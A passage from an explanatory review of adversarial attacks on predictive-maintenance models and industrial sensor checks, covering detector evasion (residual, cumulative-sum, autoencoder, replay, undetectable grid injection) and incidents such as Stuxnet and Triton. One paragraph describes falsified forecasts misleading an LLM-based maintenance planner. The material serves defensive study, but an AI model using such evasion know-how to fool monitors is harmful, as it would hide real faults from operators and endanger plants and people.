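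Arunkumar and colleagues also considered an attacker who aims for missed failures and recalculates the changes for every window. They idealised this attacker, so their figures are upper limits. In 22.1 per cent of the windows from engines with fewer than 25 cycles left, the attacker could raise the forecast far enough to produce "no action". The same attacker could cause a false alarm in every healthy window if the only defence was a fixed range of plausible forecasts. False alarms are therefore much easier to cause on this model, but the possible rate of missed failures is still high enough to be a concern.

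That 22.1 per cent is compatible with the small median upward shift of 8.8 cycles, because the median also includes healthy engines whose forecasts are already near the cap. The forecast for an engine near failure has more room to rise.

The results also depended heavily on the engine data. C-MAPSS has several parts, and the results so far come from FD001, where every engine runs under the same operating condition and develops the same type of fault. On FD004, which has six operating conditions and two types of fault, a universal pattern raised the typical error only from 14.9 to 19.5 cycles. It caused false alarms in 4.9 per cent of healthy windows, compared with 70.2 per cent on FD001.

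A false forecast also has to change somebody's decision. Arunkumar and colleagues gave the forecasts to a planner built on the language model Qwen3-14B, together with a written rule for when to order maintenance. Under attack, all 300 test queries called for immediate maintenance, but the planner ordered only an inspection in 102 of them. Overall, the attack led to a harmful order in 54 per cent of the cases where one was possible. Without the written rule, the planner ordered an overhaul for all 300 queries even when the data were genuine. It therefore couldn't miss a failure or be made worse by an attack, and the attack's success rate was zero.

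### Scores that combine both errors

Some experiments test both attacks that cause false alarms and attacks that hide faults, then merge the results. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms* (Yan, Yang and Qiu, 2021) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 20 possible faults. Its anomaly detector predicts the next measurements from the last 120 and turns the prediction errors into one anomaly score. The attacker, who knows the detector completely, raises the score on normal data to cause a false alarm and lowers it on faulty data to hide the fault.

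Yan and colleagues measured the outcome with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Largest change to a measurement (scaled units) | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9365 |
| 0.00025 | 0.8843 |
| 0.00825 | 0.6870 |
| 0.03500 | 0.6206 |

At the largest change, the detector's scores barely separate faulty data from normal data. But the AUC would also fall if the attack raised the scores of normal data only. With a fixed alarm threshold, that would cause many false alarms but no missed failures. The figures don't show whether this happened or whether the attack instead lowered the scores of faulty data, which could hide failures.

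An attacker who wants to hide a fault would also have no reason to alter the normal data. The AUC therefore combines the effects of two attacks, and it probably overstates how much either attack alone would change the ranking. To run both, the attacker would have to know at each moment whether the plant was healthy.

In a second experiment, on the FD003 part of C-MAPSS, Yan and colleagues changed the standardised readings by up to 0.065, which raised a convolutional network's typical error from 15.6 to 38.8 cycles. They mention a missed repair as a possible consequence but don't report how many forecasts were too long.

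### A wind turbine with false wind speeds

In *Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines*, Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) used real operating data, which are rare in this field. They took 11 months of ten-minute records from a 3-megawatt turbine in southern Ireland and trained models to predict faults 30 minutes ahead. With a reading every ten minutes, the formula for a useful warning leaves about 20 minutes in the worst case, which is enough time to stop the turbine but not to arrange a repair.

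The attack multiplied the wind-speed readings by 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8 in 40 per cent of the test data, but did not change the readings for the turbine's temperatures, power output, rotation speed or blade angle. Recall is the share of real faults that the model catches, so a fall in recall should mean more missed failures. The table gives the results for the strongest version of the attack, in which the false readings lasted for five records at a time.

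| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Recall, no attack | Recall, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.943 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.803 |
| XGBoost | 0.990 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Random forest | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.991 |

XGBoost and the random forest, which both combine many decision trees, withstood the attack much better than the LSTM. The abstract gives a fall in recall of up to 28 per cent, but the largest fall in the results is about 14 percentage points, for the LSTM.

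The recall figures have a more serious problem. In 22 of the experiment's 27 combinations of model, attack type and strength, recall and accuracy differ by no more than 0.001. Two separate measures would seldom agree so closely. Tusher and colleagues may have averaged recall over the healthy and faulty classes, weighted by class size, which always gives the same number as accuracy. If so, the recall figures under attack don't show how many faults the models missed.

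Suppose, though, that the recall figures are what they seem, and that half of the test records were faulty. The researchers balanced the data with artificial fault records because only 1.1 per cent of the real ones came half an hour before a fault. In 10,000 real records, about 110 would precede a fault. Without an attack, the LSTM would miss 7 of these and raise about 510 false alarms. Under attack, it would miss 22 and raise about 1,950 false alarms, or 28 a day. The misses would triple, but an operator would probably have stopped reading the alarms by then.

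The physics of the turbine also suggests that the attack would cause false alarms. Tusher and colleagues list a mismatch between wind speed and power as a possible sign of a fault. If the recorded wind speed rises from 10 to 18 metres a second and the recorded power stays the same, a healthy turbine appears to underperform. An attacker trying to hide a turbine's lost power would instead lower the recorded wind speed, which was never done in this experiment.

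### Attacks through a single variable

An attacker in a real plant may control only one sensor. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) tests attacks on models that identify the type of fault. The attacker doesn't know the model's internals and can change only one variable in each sample. The choice of variable also keeps the altered samples from standing out in a two-dimensional plot of the data.

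On the Tennessee Eastman data, this attack succeeded nearly as often as the strongest comparable attack with full knowledge of the model and control of every variable. On a dataset of steel plates, it succeeded more often. Access to a single sensor may therefore be enough to mislead a classifier.

An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave any wrong answer. In the steel plate data, every plate has a defect, so the model has no "healthy" label and a missed failure is impossible. The Tennessee Eastman result could include some missed failures, but Zhuo and colleagues summarise it as an overall success rate.

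### Why the benchmarks flatter the models

The models in these experiments often start from near-perfect scores, and for bearings those scores are probably too high. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how researchers split their data. A typical study cuts each recording into short samples and shuffles them, so samples from the same bearing are used for both training and testing. The model can then label a sample by recognising which bearing it came from, without learning what damage looks like.

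Vieira and colleagues showed the effect in a small simulation of 48 bearings, with a few features that indicated a fault and one feature unique to each bearing. The fault features allowed an accuracy of at most 90.3 per cent. When the test included bearings from the training data, one simple model scored above that theoretical limit. On new bearings, it did worse than a cruder model that had scored lower in the flawed test.

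The mistake is very common. Vieira and colleagues cite a review in which 40 of 41 studies on the Case Western Reserve data were susceptible to it, and another in which only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 divided their data rigorously. Of the 18 papers from 2025 that they examined, eight divided the samples at random, nine divided them by operating conditions such as load, and one didn't explain its method. When other researchers kept the test bearings separate, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Part of that fall could have come from having fewer bearings to train on, but the gap remained when Vieira and colleagues kept a trained model fixed and changed only the test data.

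The bearing experiment by Habibollahi Najaf Abadi uses the Case Western Reserve data, which contain only one healthy set-up, using the same two sound bearings throughout. The healthy data for the attacker's substitute model, the models under attack and the altered test samples must therefore all come from those two bearings. A model could do well by learning to recognise them and classifying everything else as faulty. This would keep missed failures close to zero, but a plant could not rely on it after fitting a new bearing.

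The dataset is also limited because experimenters cut the pits into the rings before the first recording. It therefore contains no machine that wears slowly past the alarm threshold, where small false readings work best, so the experiment may have understated the danger of missed failures.

It is hard to predict how a more realistic test would change the effect of an attack. A model that is right only half the time on new bearings already misses failures or raises false alarms without an attack, so an attacker would add fewer errors.

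C-MAPSS avoids this mistake because it has separate engines for training and testing. But every engine comes from the same simulator, and most of the attack studies use the simplest part of the dataset. The drop from 70.2 per cent on FD001 to 4.9 per cent on FD004 is a reason not to apply any of these percentages to a real fleet.

### The experiments by direction of error

The low count of missed failures is weak evidence that they are hard to cause, because most of these attacks were either designed to cause any error or tested without measuring missed failures separately. In the table, "not separated" means that the published figures combine missed failures and false alarms.

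| Study | Machine or data | Readings falsified | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habibollahi Najaf Abadi | Motor bearings | All 12 features | 498 of 658 (forest), none for two other models | 3, 4 and 1 of about 3,690 |
| Mode and colleagues | Jet engines (FD001) | 3 of 21 sensors | Not separated | Not counted, but forecasts too long on the plotted engine |
| Mode and Hoque | Jet engines (FD001) | All 14 varying sensors | Some forecasts too short | Some forecasts too long, not counted |
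| Basak and colleagues | Jet engines (FD001) | All 14 varying sensors | Not the aim | Forecasts over 10% too long rose from 21–28% to 82–87% |
| Arunkumar and colleagues, universal pattern | Jet engines (FD001) | The whole window | 70.2% of healthy windows | Not the effect of this pattern |
| Arunkumar and colleagues, idealised attacker | Jet engines (FD001) | The whole window | Up to 100% of healthy windows | Up to 22.1% of failing windows |
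| Yan and colleagues | Simulated chemical plant | All 52 measurements | Not separated | Not separated |
| Tusher and colleagues | Wind turbine | Wind speed only | Likely, not separated | Unclear, because recall nearly equals accuracy |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Simulated chemical plant, steel plates | One variable | Not separated | Not separated for the plant, impossible for the plates |

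## Why do checks on sensor data miss some false readings?

Most of the attacks in these experiments had to fool only the maintenance model. Many plants also check the sensor readings, mainly to find broken sensors. Such a check compares a reading with a reference, such as a fixed limit, a forecast or another sensor, and raises an alarm if they disagree. It misses any false reading that agrees with the reference. This is a particular problem in maintenance, because someone hiding a fault wants the readings to look normal.

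### Range limits

The simplest check rejects a reading outside the range that the sensor or machine can produce. Some versions also reject a reading that changes faster than the machine could. These limits catch broken wires and careless attackers, but not a false healthy reading, because healthy readings are always within the limits. The level indicator at Texas City would probably have passed both checks, since its false reading was plausible and drifted slowly towards normal.

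### Residual and cumulative-sum tests

A residual test compares each reading with the value that a model expects and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The model may come from physics. In a water tank, for example, the change in water level equals the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the base. But Chen, Liu and Jiang point out in *Data-Driven Detection of Stealthy IA Attacks in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) that traditional detectors generally need an exact model of the plant and its noise, which operators often lack. Operators can instead fit a model to past readings.

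A simple residual test checks each reading separately, so an attacker can add an error just below the threshold to each one. If the model predicts the next reading from the last one, these errors accumulate because each false reading becomes the starting point for the next prediction.

A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total of the residuals:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *S*ₖ + |*r*ₖ| − δ)

Here *r*ₖ is the latest residual, and δ, an allowance for ordinary noise, keeps the total near zero in normal operation. The alarm sounds when *S* passes a threshold.

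Suppose a sensor reports a tank's level every second. A simple residual test sounds an alarm when the error exceeds 5 mm. A cumulative-sum test subtracts an allowance of 2 mm from each error, adds the result to a running total, and sounds an alarm when the total exceeds 20 mm. A steady error of 3 mm never triggers the simple test, but it adds 1 mm a second to the running total, so the cumulative-sum test sounds an alarm after 21 seconds.

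An attacker who knows the settings can still get past either test. If we ignore noise, the attacker can pass the simple test while moving the reported level another 5 mm from the truth every second, or 300 mm in a minute. Under the cumulative-sum test, the attacker can use up the 20 mm threshold at once but can then add only 2 mm a second, for a total of 140 mm in a minute.

Neither test helps much against an attacker who starts before a machine wears out. This attacker can subtract the effect of wear from each reading as it grows, so the record looks like that of a sound machine, and no test on that record alone can distinguish the two. An attacker who starts later has to lower readings that are already high without causing a visible drop, and a cumulative-sum test forces the attacker to do this more slowly.

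### A change that leaves the residual the same

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proved that an attacker can sometimes keep false readings from several sensors perfectly consistent, so comparing the sensors doesn't reveal them. Comparison should still make deception harder, because the attacker has to maintain that consistency.

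A grid's control centre can't measure every quantity it needs, so it estimates some of them from meters around the network. In a common simplified model, the meters and the unknown quantities have a linear relation:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

- *z* is the list of meter readings.
- *x* is the list of unknowns, such as voltage angles at the grid's junctions.
- *H* is a table of numbers, set by the grid's wiring, that gives the effect of each unknown on each meter.
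- *e* is the list of measurement errors.

The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, and suspects a bad reading if the residual is too large. Now suppose that an attacker adds a change *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any error the attacker wants in the estimate. The estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

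(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

This is the same residual as before, so the test gives the same result however large *c* is.

In one example, three equally accurate meters measure *x*, 2*x* and 3*x*, with small errors, where *x* is unknown. The best estimate of *x* from their readings *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ is (*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 3*z*₃) / 14. The true value is 10, and an attacker wants the control centre to believe that it is 6. To shift the estimate by *c* = −4, the attacker lowers the readings by 4, 8 and 12.

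| Case | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimate of *x* | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.1 | 20.1 | 29.9 | 10.00 | 0.03 |
| All three meters falsified | 6.1 | 12.1 | 17.9 | 6.00 | 0.03 |
| Meters 2 and 3 falsified, meter 1 trusted | 10.1 | 12.1 | 17.9 | 6.29 | 15.69 |

If the attacker can't change meter 1, the sum of squared residuals rises more than 500-fold and the test sounds an alarm. But the control centre also needs to know which meter to trust. A traditional method is to discard the reading with the largest residual. Here that is meter 1, with a residual of 3.8, compared with 0.5 and 1.0 for the false meters. Discarding it would remove the only true reading and leave two false readings consistent with a value of about 6. Liu and colleagues note that this method works well only when the errors in different meters are unrelated.

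With more unknowns, one trusted meter is usually not enough. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) proved in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that protecting a basic set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks. A basic set is a smallest group of meters from which the control centre can calculate every unknown.

In the three-meter example the attacker needs every meter, but a few may be enough in a large grid because each meter's reading depends on only a few of the unknowns. Liu and colleagues simulated a grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters. The attacker usually needed ten meters to put a chosen error into one unknown. An attacker who would accept any error and could choose the most useful meters needed four.

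These attacks required detailed knowledge of the grid, which power companies usually keep secret, and the simulations used the simplified linear model. But *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack by someone who didn't know the grid's wiring or its detectors, simulated on a 300-junction grid with the full nonlinear equations. On average, the attack evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84 per cent of the time and two standard residual tests 83 and 86 per cent of the time.

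A detector that learns only from measurements may have little advantage over an attacker who has learned from the same measurements. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the grid's wiring plan to the detector. This helped separate false readings from true ones in simulations of four grids.

### Learned detectors and replayed data

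Few factories can be described by equations as exact as a power grid's, so researchers often train a neural network on normal readings instead. One common type, the autoencoder, learns to reproduce its input. It reproduces normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. An alarm sounds when the average squared error across all sensors is too high.

A check on the average squared error across sensors can miss a large error in one of them. If 81 of 82 sensors have no error, the remaining one can be off by about nine times (√82) the error allowed when all 82 are equally wrong.

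*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) tested a reconstruction-based detector on data from a water distribution testbed in Singapore. The detector learned from 14 days of normal readings from 82 sensors. The test data contained 15 deliberate disruptions of the physical process. Before any concealment, the detector flagged 68% of the disrupted time, a recall of 0.68.

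An attacker who knew the detector could reduce recall to 0.12 by changing four sensors. For each disruption, these were the four sensors that an unrestricted attack had changed most often, so this is close to a best case for the attacker. But an attacker limited to the sensors on one controller did equally well. An attacker who didn't know the detector and had only recordings of normal operation still reduced recall to 0.27 with four sensors.

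Erba and colleagues also ran the attack live on the testbed, controlling all the sensor values. The detector caught four of five disruptions without concealment and none with it.

A simpler method is to replay old readings from a normal period, as the Stuxnet malware did while it sabotaged centrifuges. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay increases the number of alarms unless the attacker controls at least 95 per cent of the readings. Their detailed results for the testbed are less clear-cut:

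| Sensors changed, of 82 | Recall with replayed readings | Recall when the attacker knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Replaying old readings from 15 to 60 sensors made the disruptions easier to detect, but replaying them from ten or fewer, or from 70 or more, made detection harder. The choice of sensors also mattered. In a simulated water system with 43 sensors, replaying a selection of up to 35 generally raised recall above its normal 0.60, but replaying all the sensors on one controller lowered it to 0.36. This is probably because those sensors measure the same part of the system and their old readings still match each other.

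### Why correlation between sensors matters

Replay fails when old readings contradict the current ones from other sensors. Suppose that two thermometers on a pump normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.98. If each reading is expressed in standard deviations from its average, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − 0.98)) = 0.2.

Lowering one reading by one standard deviation leaves it well within its normal range but shifts the difference by five of its own standard deviations. A replayed reading is unrelated to the pump's current state, so the standard deviation of the difference rises to √2, about seven times its usual size. An attacker who lowers both readings by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged, just as the change *a* = *Hc* left the residual unchanged.

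A correlation check exposes a hidden fault only if a sensor that the attacker can't alter also responds to that fault. At East Palestine, the failing bearing was far hotter than the one at the other end of its axle, and that difference was a sign of trouble. If an attacker had lowered the hot reading to match the other, a correlation check would have supported the false reading.

### A hydraulic rig with a good detector and many blind spots

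Engineers often test a detector by corrupting readings at random. In October 2026, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues showed in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* that this can be misleading. They used public data from a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels and 2,205 working cycles. The four prediction tasks were to assess the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure).

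The detector worked on five summary numbers from each channel, such as the mean and the maximum, 85 in all. From normal data, it found eight combinations of these numbers that hardly ever vary, and it raised an alarm when they varied too much. The simulated attacker could multiply all of a channel's readings by one factor and add a constant. The researchers then recalculated the summary numbers from the altered readings, so the attacker could produce only combinations that a signal could have.

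The detector raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of normal cycles and caught 82.8 per cent of random corruptions of a single channel. Chebolu and colleagues then audited groups of one to four channels on each of the four tasks. In 64.7 per cent of these group-task pairs, the detector was blind to first order, meaning that the attacker could change the prediction while the eight combinations stayed the same, apart from effects that grow with the square of the change. For a change of 1 per cent, these effects are around 0.01 per cent.

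The two percentages measure different things because the random corruptions affected one channel at a time, while an attacker could coordinate up to four. The 64.7 per cent is also not the share of attacks that would succeed, since a change large enough to alter the diagnosis may still trigger the alarm. The result depends heavily on how many combinations the detector checks. It was blind in at least 98.9 per cent of the pairs when it checked four or fewer combinations, and had no complete blind spots when it checked all 85.

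Even without a complete blind spot, a detector may respond very weakly to some changes. The visibility margin measures this as the smallest change in the residual that an attacker must cause to shift the prediction by one unit:

Γ = the minimum of ‖*Jb*‖ over all *b* with *u* · *b* = 1

- *b* is the list of the attacker's changes.
- *Jb* is the resulting change in the residual, and ‖*Jb*‖ is its size.
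- *u* · *b* is the resulting change in the prediction.

The formula uses slopes at one operating point, so it is accurate only for small changes. A margin of zero means that, to first order, the detector cannot detect the false reading.

In the three-meter example, the prediction is the estimate of *x*. The margin is 0 if the attacker controls all three meters, about 1.04 if meter 1 is trusted, and about 5.02 if meter 3 is trusted. Protecting meter 3 exposes an attack much more clearly than protecting meter 1 because meter 3 has the greatest influence on the estimate.

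The margin for the same two sensors can vary widely between tasks. With one temperature sensor and one vibration sensor on the rig, the margin for the cooler was about 450 times as large as the margin for the accumulator. Attacks designed for each task shifted the accumulator prediction about 160 times as far as the cooler prediction.

### Errors that falsely reassure

Unlike most of the earlier experiments, the hydraulic study counted the dangerous error separately. A falsely reassuring error is one in which the model was right before the attack but then reports a healthier condition than the true one. For example, it might report full cooling efficiency when the cooler has deteriorated. Chebolu and colleagues compared several attacks that changed one or two channels:

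- An attack that pushed the prediction as hard as possible, without regard to the detector, caused the most falsely reassuring errors. It also triggered the alarm at least 94.8 per cent of the time.
- An attack that only tried to avoid the detector caused these errors in 5.1 to 7.3 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers split the data. It triggered the alarm in a median of 36.5 per cent of cases.
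- An attack based on the visibility margin caused them in 11.9 to 16.9 per cent of cases and triggered the alarm in a median of 49.2 per cent.

The detector was therefore useful against a crude attack. The margin-based attack triggered more alarms than the one that only tried to avoid the detector, but it caused more undetected, falsely reassuring errors in four of the five splits. Its advantage was mainly in small changes.

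Defenders can use the margin to decide which sensors to audit first. They calculate it for many groups of sensors and start with the smallest values. For each group they then simulate a full attack to see whether it can hide a fault without triggering the alarm. Calculating a margin takes about 85 millionths of a second, around 70 times less than searching for an attack. Chebolu and colleagues tried this on 680 cases, of which 94 contained a successful attack. The table gives the median number of successful attacks found in each of the five splits:

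| How the defender orders the checks | First 10 checks | First 25 | First 50 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| By distance from the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| By influence on the prediction | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| By visibility margin | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Ranking by the margin worked much better than random order, but no better overall than the simpler ranking by influence on the prediction. The margin does explain which changes the detector can't detect, but it is a poor guide to the size of the damage. Across all operating states and attacks on the rig, its rank correlation with harm was only −0.075, where a reliable guide would be close to −1.

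Two neural-network detectors had no complete blind spots on the same rig, but their margins varied widely. Attacks based on the margin still revealed at least 24 vulnerable combinations of sensors and task for each network in every split. The study covered one laboratory rig and a set of crop statistics, so its percentages may not apply to a working plant.

### Judging a detector by the harm possible before an alarm

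An adaptive attacker knows the alarm threshold and stays below it, so every detector has a detection rate of zero and the rate is of little use for comparing detectors. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed instead measuring how much harm the attacker can do without triggering an alarm.

At each alarm threshold, their method compares the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause with the average time between false alarms. A lower threshold limits the attacker more but disturbs operators with more false alarms. The better detector allows less harm for the same number of false alarms.

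Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks, each lasting about 40 minutes, on a tank in a room-sized water treatment plant. The controller stops filling the tank when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. An attacker can therefore cause an overflow by making the reported level rise more slowly than the true level until it is 0.3 metres too low. A simple residual test let the attacker spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A cumulative-sum test prevented the spill with about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

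A more accurate model of the process also slowed the attacker. In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to lower the water's pH below 5, which is acidic enough to damage the filters. Doing this without raising an alarm took more than five minutes with the best of three models and less than three minutes with the other two. None of the models could prevent it indefinitely.

For predictive maintenance, the equivalent measure is the longest delay an attacker can add to a warning without being noticed. The plant in the earlier bearing example could tolerate a 20-hour delay, so a check that limits the delay to ten hours would preserve a useful warning, but one that allows 30 hours would not, even if both caught the same share of random errors. If the attacker starts before the wear is visible and controls every sensor that responds to it, checks on the data alone cannot limit the delay.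 The limit then comes from other evidence, such as an inspection or a separately wired protective trip.

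## Has anyone hidden a failure this way outside the laboratory?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of false readings deceiving a predictive-maintenance model. The closest is Stuxnet, malware that attacked uranium centrifuges in Iran while showing the control room recordings of normal operation. In the other best-known attacks on industrial plants, intruders stopped machines, cut off operators or tampered with safety equipment, and the published accounts describe no falsified measurements.

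Security specialists distinguish between loss of view, in which operators can no longer see the state of the plant, loss of control, in which they can no longer operate it, and manipulation of view, in which they see a false state. Only manipulation of view can make a failing machine look healthy. Operators who see a blank screen send somebody to check the machine, but they have no reason to do so when the readings look normal.

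| Attack | False readings | What the attackers reached | What still showed the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, pressure attack | Yes, recorded sensor values | Controllers of the protection system | Centrifuges that broke early |
| Stuxnet, speed attack | Probably, a normal speed | Motor controllers | Noise, the protection system |
| Triton, 2017 | None reported | Safety controllers | The controllers' own self-check |
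| Ukraine, 2015 | None reported | Grid control software | Customers without power |
| Poland, 2025 | None reported | Controllers and communications | Lost contact, a stopped turbine |

### Stuxnet: 21 seconds of normal readings

The plant at Natanz enriched uranium in cascades, which were groups of 164 centrifuges. The centrifuges broke often, so Iran built a protection system that let the others keep running. When a centrifuge vibrated too much, valves cut it off from its neighbours. If the gas pressure then rose, an exhaust valve opened to relieve it.

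The control-system specialist Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed two separate attacks from the code and from pictures of the plant. The earlier one turned the protection system against the centrifuges:

1. Malicious code in the controllers placed itself between the incoming sensor signals and the plant's own control program.
2. It recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds.
3. It played the recording in a loop to the control program, the operators' screens and any alarm software.
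4. It closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but could not leave. The rising pressure put extra stress on the rotors.

The recording alone would not have been enough, because a small pressure controller with its own sensor operated each exhaust valve and would have opened it when the pressure rose. Langner concludes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers falsified the calibration of these sensors so that any pressure counted as normal. If so, the separate sensors gave no protection, because the pressure controllers had a data link to the infected ones, through which their settings could be changed.

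*Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis of the early version by the security company Symantec, also describes how the malware replayed normal values while valves closed. Symantec had previously found an unfinished copy of the same routine in a later version. According to its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, that copy recorded the inputs once per second for 21 seconds and would have attacked for about seven minutes, then waited about 35 days. The recording would have played about 20 times in each attack. Noise in real sensors almost never repeats exactly, so a check for repeated sequences could have exposed the loop.

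Replay also worked here because the attack was short. A recording made just before an attack includes whatever wear the machine already has. To hide a bearing that deteriorates over weeks, an attacker would need older recordings and have to keep them consistent with changes in load and temperature. Stuxnet avoided much of this difficulty by controlling the inputs together, which fits the finding by Erba and colleagues that replay works best when the attacker controls nearly all the sensors.

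The second attack, from 2009, ran the rotors about a third too fast for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. The two analyses disagree about how it hid these changes. According to the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Stuxnet played recorded normal speeds back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this a common misconception and argues that the malware merely suspended the control program, so the controller's memory kept the last speed from before the attack. In either case, a screen displaying rotor speed would have shown a normal value.

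The speed attack left other evidence untouched. The protection system still worked and could isolate any centrifuge that broke. Staff could also have heard 164 or more rotors slow down and speed up, if they had taken off their ear protection.

The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* links Stuxnet to the removal of about 1,000 centrifuges, and quotes President Ahmadinejad's admission that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. Langner points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause.

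Stuxnet fed false readings to people, alarm software and an ordinary control program, not to a machine-learning model. It also caused the damage it concealed, whereas an attack on predictive maintenance could simply hide wear that was happening anyway. But Langner believes the attackers wanted to shorten the rotors' lives without destroying them at once, and condition monitoring exists to find early wear. A maintenance model that took its data from the infected controllers would probably have received the same false readings as the operators.

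Stuxnet falsified what operators saw, and so did the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers in its attacks on US water systems, though nothing published suggests that the group was hiding worn machinery.

### Triton: an attack on the protective trip

In 2017 intruders gained access to the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers shut the process down when a measurement becomes dangerous. According to FireEye, the security company that investigated, the intruders took over an engineer's workstation and used malware, later named Triton, to reprogram the controllers.

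The attack was discovered because the controllers shut the plant down. Each controller has redundant processors that compare their programs, and a failed comparison triggered the shutdown, as designed. FireEye thought the attackers had caused this by accident while preparing to do physical damage. Engineers had attributed a similar shutdown two months earlier to an equipment fault.

A US indictment unsealed in 2022 alleged that the attackers designed the Triton malware to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared normal. The public record does not show that they falsified sensor readings or touched a maintenance model. Nobody was hurt, and there was no explosion or release of toxic gas.

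Triton matters because a protective trip is often the last safeguard that still works when sensor readings are false. An attacker who deceived the monitoring model and also disabled the trip could let an undetected fault destroy the machine. The two attacks on record each achieved part of this, as Stuxnet falsified the readings and Triton reached the trip.

### Ukraine and Poland: blinded operators and stopped machines

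On 23 December 2015, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) reports that they logged in remotely, probably with stolen passwords, and opened circuit breakers. They then wiped computers, including operators' displays in at least one case, and disabled equipment connecting the substations to the control centre. CISA's team relied on interviews and could not examine the technical evidence.

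*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, an information-sharing body for the electricity industry, also concludes that the attackers caused the outages by operating the control systems directly. Neither account describes false measurements, so Mode and colleagues are wrong to list the attack as false data injection.

The attackers flooded one company's call centre with thousands of telephone calls, so customers could not get through to report that their power was out. This blocked a source of accurate information about the failure that did not depend on sensors.

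The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 were also openly destructive. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares them to arson. At 30 or more wind and solar farms, intruders damaged the controllers that report to the grid operator. The operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but they kept generating electricity. A trade article, *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, calls this a loss of view and control.

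In two cases the intruders also deleted files from protection relays, the devices that detect and isolate electrical faults. The relays shut down and would not restart. A fault at one of those sites might then not have been isolated, though CERT Polska reports no such case.

On the same day, intruders tried to erase data at a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked them. At a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, they stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system and locked them with a password. Operators restored the controllers from backups, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

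A maintenance model at any of these sites would have been more likely to receive no data than false data. Missing data can still delay a warning, but the operators knew something had gone wrong. An attacker who wants to hide a failure has to keep operators from knowing that.

### Two accidents that the research literature treats as attacks

Mode and colleagues introduce their jet-engine experiment with two more examples from the real world, and the official investigations support neither.

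The US–Canada task force that investigated the blackout of 14 August 2003 found no evidence that malicious actors had caused it or contributed to it, although it has been listed as a disaster caused by false data injection. The blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the northeastern US and Ontario. The task force's final report, published in 2004, traced it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working shortly after 2:14 pm. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim, and its operators received no alarms. A neighbouring utility telephoned about a fault on one of the lines, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of it.

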